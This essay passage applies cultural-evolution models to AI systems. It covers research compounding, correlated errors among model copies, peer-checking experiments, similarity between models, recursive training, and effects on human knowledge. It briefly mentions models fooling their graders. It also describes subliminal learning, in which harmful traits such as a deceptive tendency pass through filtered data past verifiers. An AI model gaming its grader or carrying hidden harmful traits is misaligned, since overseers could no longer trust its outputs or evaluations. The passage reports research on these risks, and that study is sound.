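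The same arithmetic favours any habit that helps everywhere, including good ones such as checking one's work. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. Variety therefore spreads general habits, but the graders' criteria determine whether those habits are the right ones. A model that is good at fooling its grader has the same advantage as the careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations.

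### Do the laboratories' own gains compound?

If AI models help researchers build better models, which then help even more, progress could accelerate. In one small measured example, AlphaEvolve sped up an operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. If every generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. Any large acceleration would require AI to do much more of the research.

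Even then, the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI instantly did a quarter of a company's research and everything else took as long as before, the company would progress about a third faster. If AI did 90%, the company would progress at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. The actual gain could be smaller, since the AI's work takes time and people have to review it, or larger, if AI does useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

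A laboratory could track how quickly its models improve, but a steady rate would not prove that AI contributes little. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, much as learning takes more effort in Mesoudi's model as knowledge accumulates. Progress might therefore have slowed without help from AI.

The rate of improvement alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how fast the same laboratory would have progressed without AI. A company that uses AI in all its research has no comparison group, like a physician who bleeds every patient and never sees how patients fare without bleeding. A better test would give similar research projects to teams with and without AI and compare how well their finished models perform.

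Such a test would be slow and expensive because finding out whether a new way of training a large model is better can take weeks and an enormous amount of computing, however quickly AI can suggest things to try. Code is much quicker to check, since a computer can time it within seconds, and AlphaEvolve can try thousands of variants. Compounding may therefore be slower than the fastest results suggest.

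## Variety and exchange among AI models

A company can run a million copies of its best AI model at once. A million learners would be an enormous population in Henrich's model of cultural change, but his learners all turn out differently, while copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps.

Suppose an adviser answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If three such advisers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 is almost always right. If all 101 always give the same answer, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Copies of one AI model fall between these extremes, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them is as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2,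 averaging estimates from a million copies is about as accurate as averaging five independent estimates.

Extra copies of a model help more with searching than with judging. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem, a million attempts will almost certainly include a solution, and a verifier such as Lean can pick it out. But running more copies won't find an approach that the model never tries.

Copies of a model can also gather different information. Copies working in a thousand hospitals would encounter a thousand sets of patients who were not in the training data, much as each of Prystawski's learners made a separate observation. A copy's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so the other copies learn nothing from what it finds. Later models can learn from these observations only if a developer saves them and uses them for training. The effective population therefore depends on how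 differently the models err and how much new information reaches their successors, and much less on how many copies are running.

### Four models that check one another

Zhuang tested whether four models from different developers, each with between 1 billion and about 4 billion weights, can improve together. In each round, the system generated problems near the limit of what the group could solve, and each model worked on them alone. A solution was kept only if every other model accepted it. The models then ranked the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared store. Once 1,024 checked solutions had accumulated, the models trained on them.

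A unanimous vote among checkers is a strict test only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 30% of solutions are right, and that each of three checkers accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If they judge independently, all three accept 73% of the right solutions but only 3% of the wrong ones, so 92% of the stored solutions are right. If the checkers are copies that always agree, they accept the same solutions as a single checker would, and only 56% of the stored solutions are right.

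The table gives each model's average percentage score on four mathematics and science tests. The middle column shows the best result from six methods that Zhuang classifies as isolated learning.

| Model | Before training | Best isolated method | Trained in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

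Training in the group raised scores by 8.8 to 18.9 points but beat the best isolated method by only 2.9 to 6.5 points, so much of the gain was possible without a group.

Peer checking mattered more than any other part of the system. Training with the full system raised the four models' average from about 41.5% to 54.8%. When the models trained on unchecked solutions, their average fell to 37.8% instead of rising. Without the shared store, it still rose to 49.6%.

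Mixed groups improved faster than uniform ones and levelled off at a higher score, and the weaker models gained most. Some of this is probably ordinary teaching, since a weak model can catch up by training on a stronger one's solutions without any model discovering anything new. Gemma 3's gain is better evidence of accumulation, because it was the strongest of the four models and had no better one to learn from. It scored 5 points higher in the group than with any method that trained it in isolation.

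The study has one author and covers only small models. It also concentrates on mathematics, where agreement is unusually informative because there are many wrong answers and only one right one. The hardest of the four tests has just 30 problems, so BitCPM4's rise from 3.0% to 4.9% on it is less than one extra problem solved. Zhuang also warns that training on shared solutions may make the models more alike. That would make their votes less independent and weaken the check that produced the gains.

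### How similar different models already are

Models from different companies may be fairly similar to begin with. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

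These scores look high beside those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe the low figures as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher because they share a subject and a format. They found that pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Some excess similarity remains, because pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

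It is also unclear whether people would be more varied than AI models. In the original data that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, 90% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Different instructions can make models' writing more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety more than tripled. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

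Neither study shows how many independent judges a group of models is equivalent to. That depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, and two models that both compare time to a river might still fail on different proofs.

### Where a chain of models settles

Models can also pass text along a chain without being trained on it, as Bartlett's volunteers did with "The War of the Ghosts". In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 texts written by people. At each of 50 steps, a model rephrased the text it received, continued it or wrote a new text inspired by it. The researchers repeated this with six models, all old by 2026 standards, and tracked each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

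To find where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final state from its initial one. If the final length were 800 characters plus a fifth of the initial length, a text of 3,000 characters would end at 1,400 and one of 500 at 900. Another 50 steps would bring them to 1,080 and 980. Both are approaching the attractor, 1,000. The attractor is stronger when the final length depends less on the initial one.

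The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, which fits the idea that close copying protects a tradition from the learners' own tendencies. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing, but the models differed in other respects. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Differences between models after one step also did not always last. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

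A straight line only roughly describes where texts end up. With the two Llama models, texts split into two groups, one more positive than the other, and a single attractor cannot represent both. The four measures also don't capture whether the content stayed true or useful. But the experiment shows that models have different tendencies, so a text that passes through several of them might not drift as far in any one direction.

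### What one line of models can learn from another

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied two models that learned from each other. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on some of the same books. Over 15 generations, both models then trained on their original data, on text the two had generated, or on an equal mixture. Error in the table is the average penalty per token, so lower is better.

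| Later training data | Science model's error on mathematics | Mathematics model's error on mathematics | Similarity of their answers to science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (start) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Original data only | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Half original, half generated | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| Generated text only | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.86 |

After training on the mixture, the science model became much better at mathematics, although it never saw the original mathematics questions and answers. The mathematics model kept nearly all of its skill when trained on the mixture, but lost it when trained only on generated text. Information that is new to a model can therefore help it even when another model wrote the text.

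Exchange also made the models more alike, which reduces what each can gain from the other. They had benefited because they had first learned different things, as the separate pairs had in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. The study's design probably increased the benefit, because the researchers had the models complete examples from the two specialised collections, which kept the generated text close to the subjects they later tested. Web pages written with AI would be much less focused on those subjects.

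Distillation is a deliberate form of this exchange. By training a student model on the output of another company's model, a developer can acquire abilities without repeating the years of work that produced them. Those abilities spread quickly and survive if the original model disappears. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and is then less likely to detect them when it checks the teacher's work. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could explain why models from different companies give similar answers. The companies do not publish enough about their training to show whether either explanation is correct.

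### Traits that nobody selected

A student model may also pick up traits that no reader could find in its teacher's output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a tendency to favour owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and trained a student on the remaining data, and the student acquired the same trait. Broadly harmful behaviour passed on in the same way, and traits also passed through code and mathematical reasoning. They found this effect, which they call *subliminal learning*, only when teacher and student had started from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

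A toy example suggests how one model could pass a preference for owls to another through numbers. Suppose that one weight affects both how often a model writes the digit 7 and how often it names the owl as its favourite animal. Training the teacher to favour owls raises this weight, so the teacher also writes more 7s. A student that starts with identical weights and trains on the teacher's numbers learns to write more 7s by raising the same weight, so it also names owls more often. If the student is an unrelated model, different weights control the digit, and it learns only to write more 7s.

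Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in two open models using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was weak when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the text. One model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when they removed the standard instruction it had seen during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that training all the weights did not pass on traits in three open models.

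The effect may therefore matter little when developers train a large model from scratch, which updates all of its weights. But the original study found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers also acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic, so it is uncertain whether more complex traits would pass on the same way.

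If such a channel exists, selection cannot control everything that passes through it. A verifier changes how common a trait is only if it accepts output from models with the trait more or less often than output from models without it. A check on mathematical answers accepts a correct solution whether or not the model that wrote it also tends to deceive people, so a student model trained on the solution could acquire that tendency along with the mathematics. The gene for a vision disorder spread on Pingelap in much the same way.

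The same channel can also carry useful traits that nobody deliberately selected, just as someone who copies a whole bow also copies its sinew plaiting. A student model might acquire a useful habit that its developers never measured, such as checking its own work. A narrower channel would lose such benefits along with the hidden faults.

Developers can partly choose which risk to take by choosing the teacher model. A teacher from an unrelated line of models should pass on only what its text contains, including any visible mistakes, while one from the same line may also pass on hidden traits, good or bad. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations consider where models and training data came from as well as how the models behave. Zhuang's models were trained with LoRA, the method most prone to subliminal learning, but their different origins probably protected them from one another's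 hidden traits.

### Effects on the variety of human culture

People learn from AI too, so a lack of variety among models could also affect human culture. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extended Henrich's model to study this in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They assume that AI lowers both α, the usual loss when learners copy the most skilled person, and β, the scatter among their results. In their main example, using AI only for suggestions reduces the loss by 20% and the scatter by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work reduces each by 50%.

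The table shows the results of Henrich's formula with these figures, for 4,000 learners and a skill whose loss was originally eight times the scatter. Results are in units of the original scatter.

| Use of AI by everyone | Average learner's distance below the best teacher | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | +0.87 |
| For suggestions | 5.9 | +2.03 |
| For most of the work | 3.7 | +0.44 |

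Learners get the best immediate results by letting AI do most of the work. But if everyone does this, skill grows at half the rate it would without AI, because the next generation has fewer exceptional results to copy. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, groups that relied heavily on AI led for 18 generations before groups that used it for suggestions overtook them. Heavy use still became dominant when everyone mixed freely. Using AI for suggestions prevailed only when people learned mostly within their own group, which gave its slower benefits time to appear.

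This result depends on the assumed numbers. The model assumes that heavy use cuts the scatter by 50%. If the cut were less than about 32%, heavy use would be the best choice in the long run as well. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments, such as one that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, in which AI improved individual creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. These experiments support the assumption that AI reduces variety, but they cover a single round and cannot supply the figures for a model of many generations. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that AI might speed up learning so much that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls. In their model, AI only helps people copy one another, so the model leaves out discoveries that AI makes itself, such as AlphaEvolve's faster way to multiply grids of numbers.

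In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who choose between paying full price for a sample from the full range of knowledge and paying less for an AI sample that leaves out whatever is far from the average. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples, and Peterson measures its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples were the same price as full samples, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper.

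Knowledge kept narrowing only when each new generation assumed that existing public knowledge covered everything that could be known. Without this generational turnover, knowledge narrowed and then stabilized. It also narrowed less when people were quicker to notice that the easily obtained samples had become less valuable, since rare knowledge is worth more when everyone else neglects it.

The AI in Peterson's main example is very limited, since it never supplies the outermost 40% or so of what there is to know. When it omitted only the most extreme few per cent, the effect was minimal. Peterson also assumes that AI makes only common knowledge easier to get. A historian who uses AI to read letters in a language that few people know gets rare knowledge more easily, and in Peterson's model, easier access to the full range of knowledge would bring public knowledge closer to the truth.
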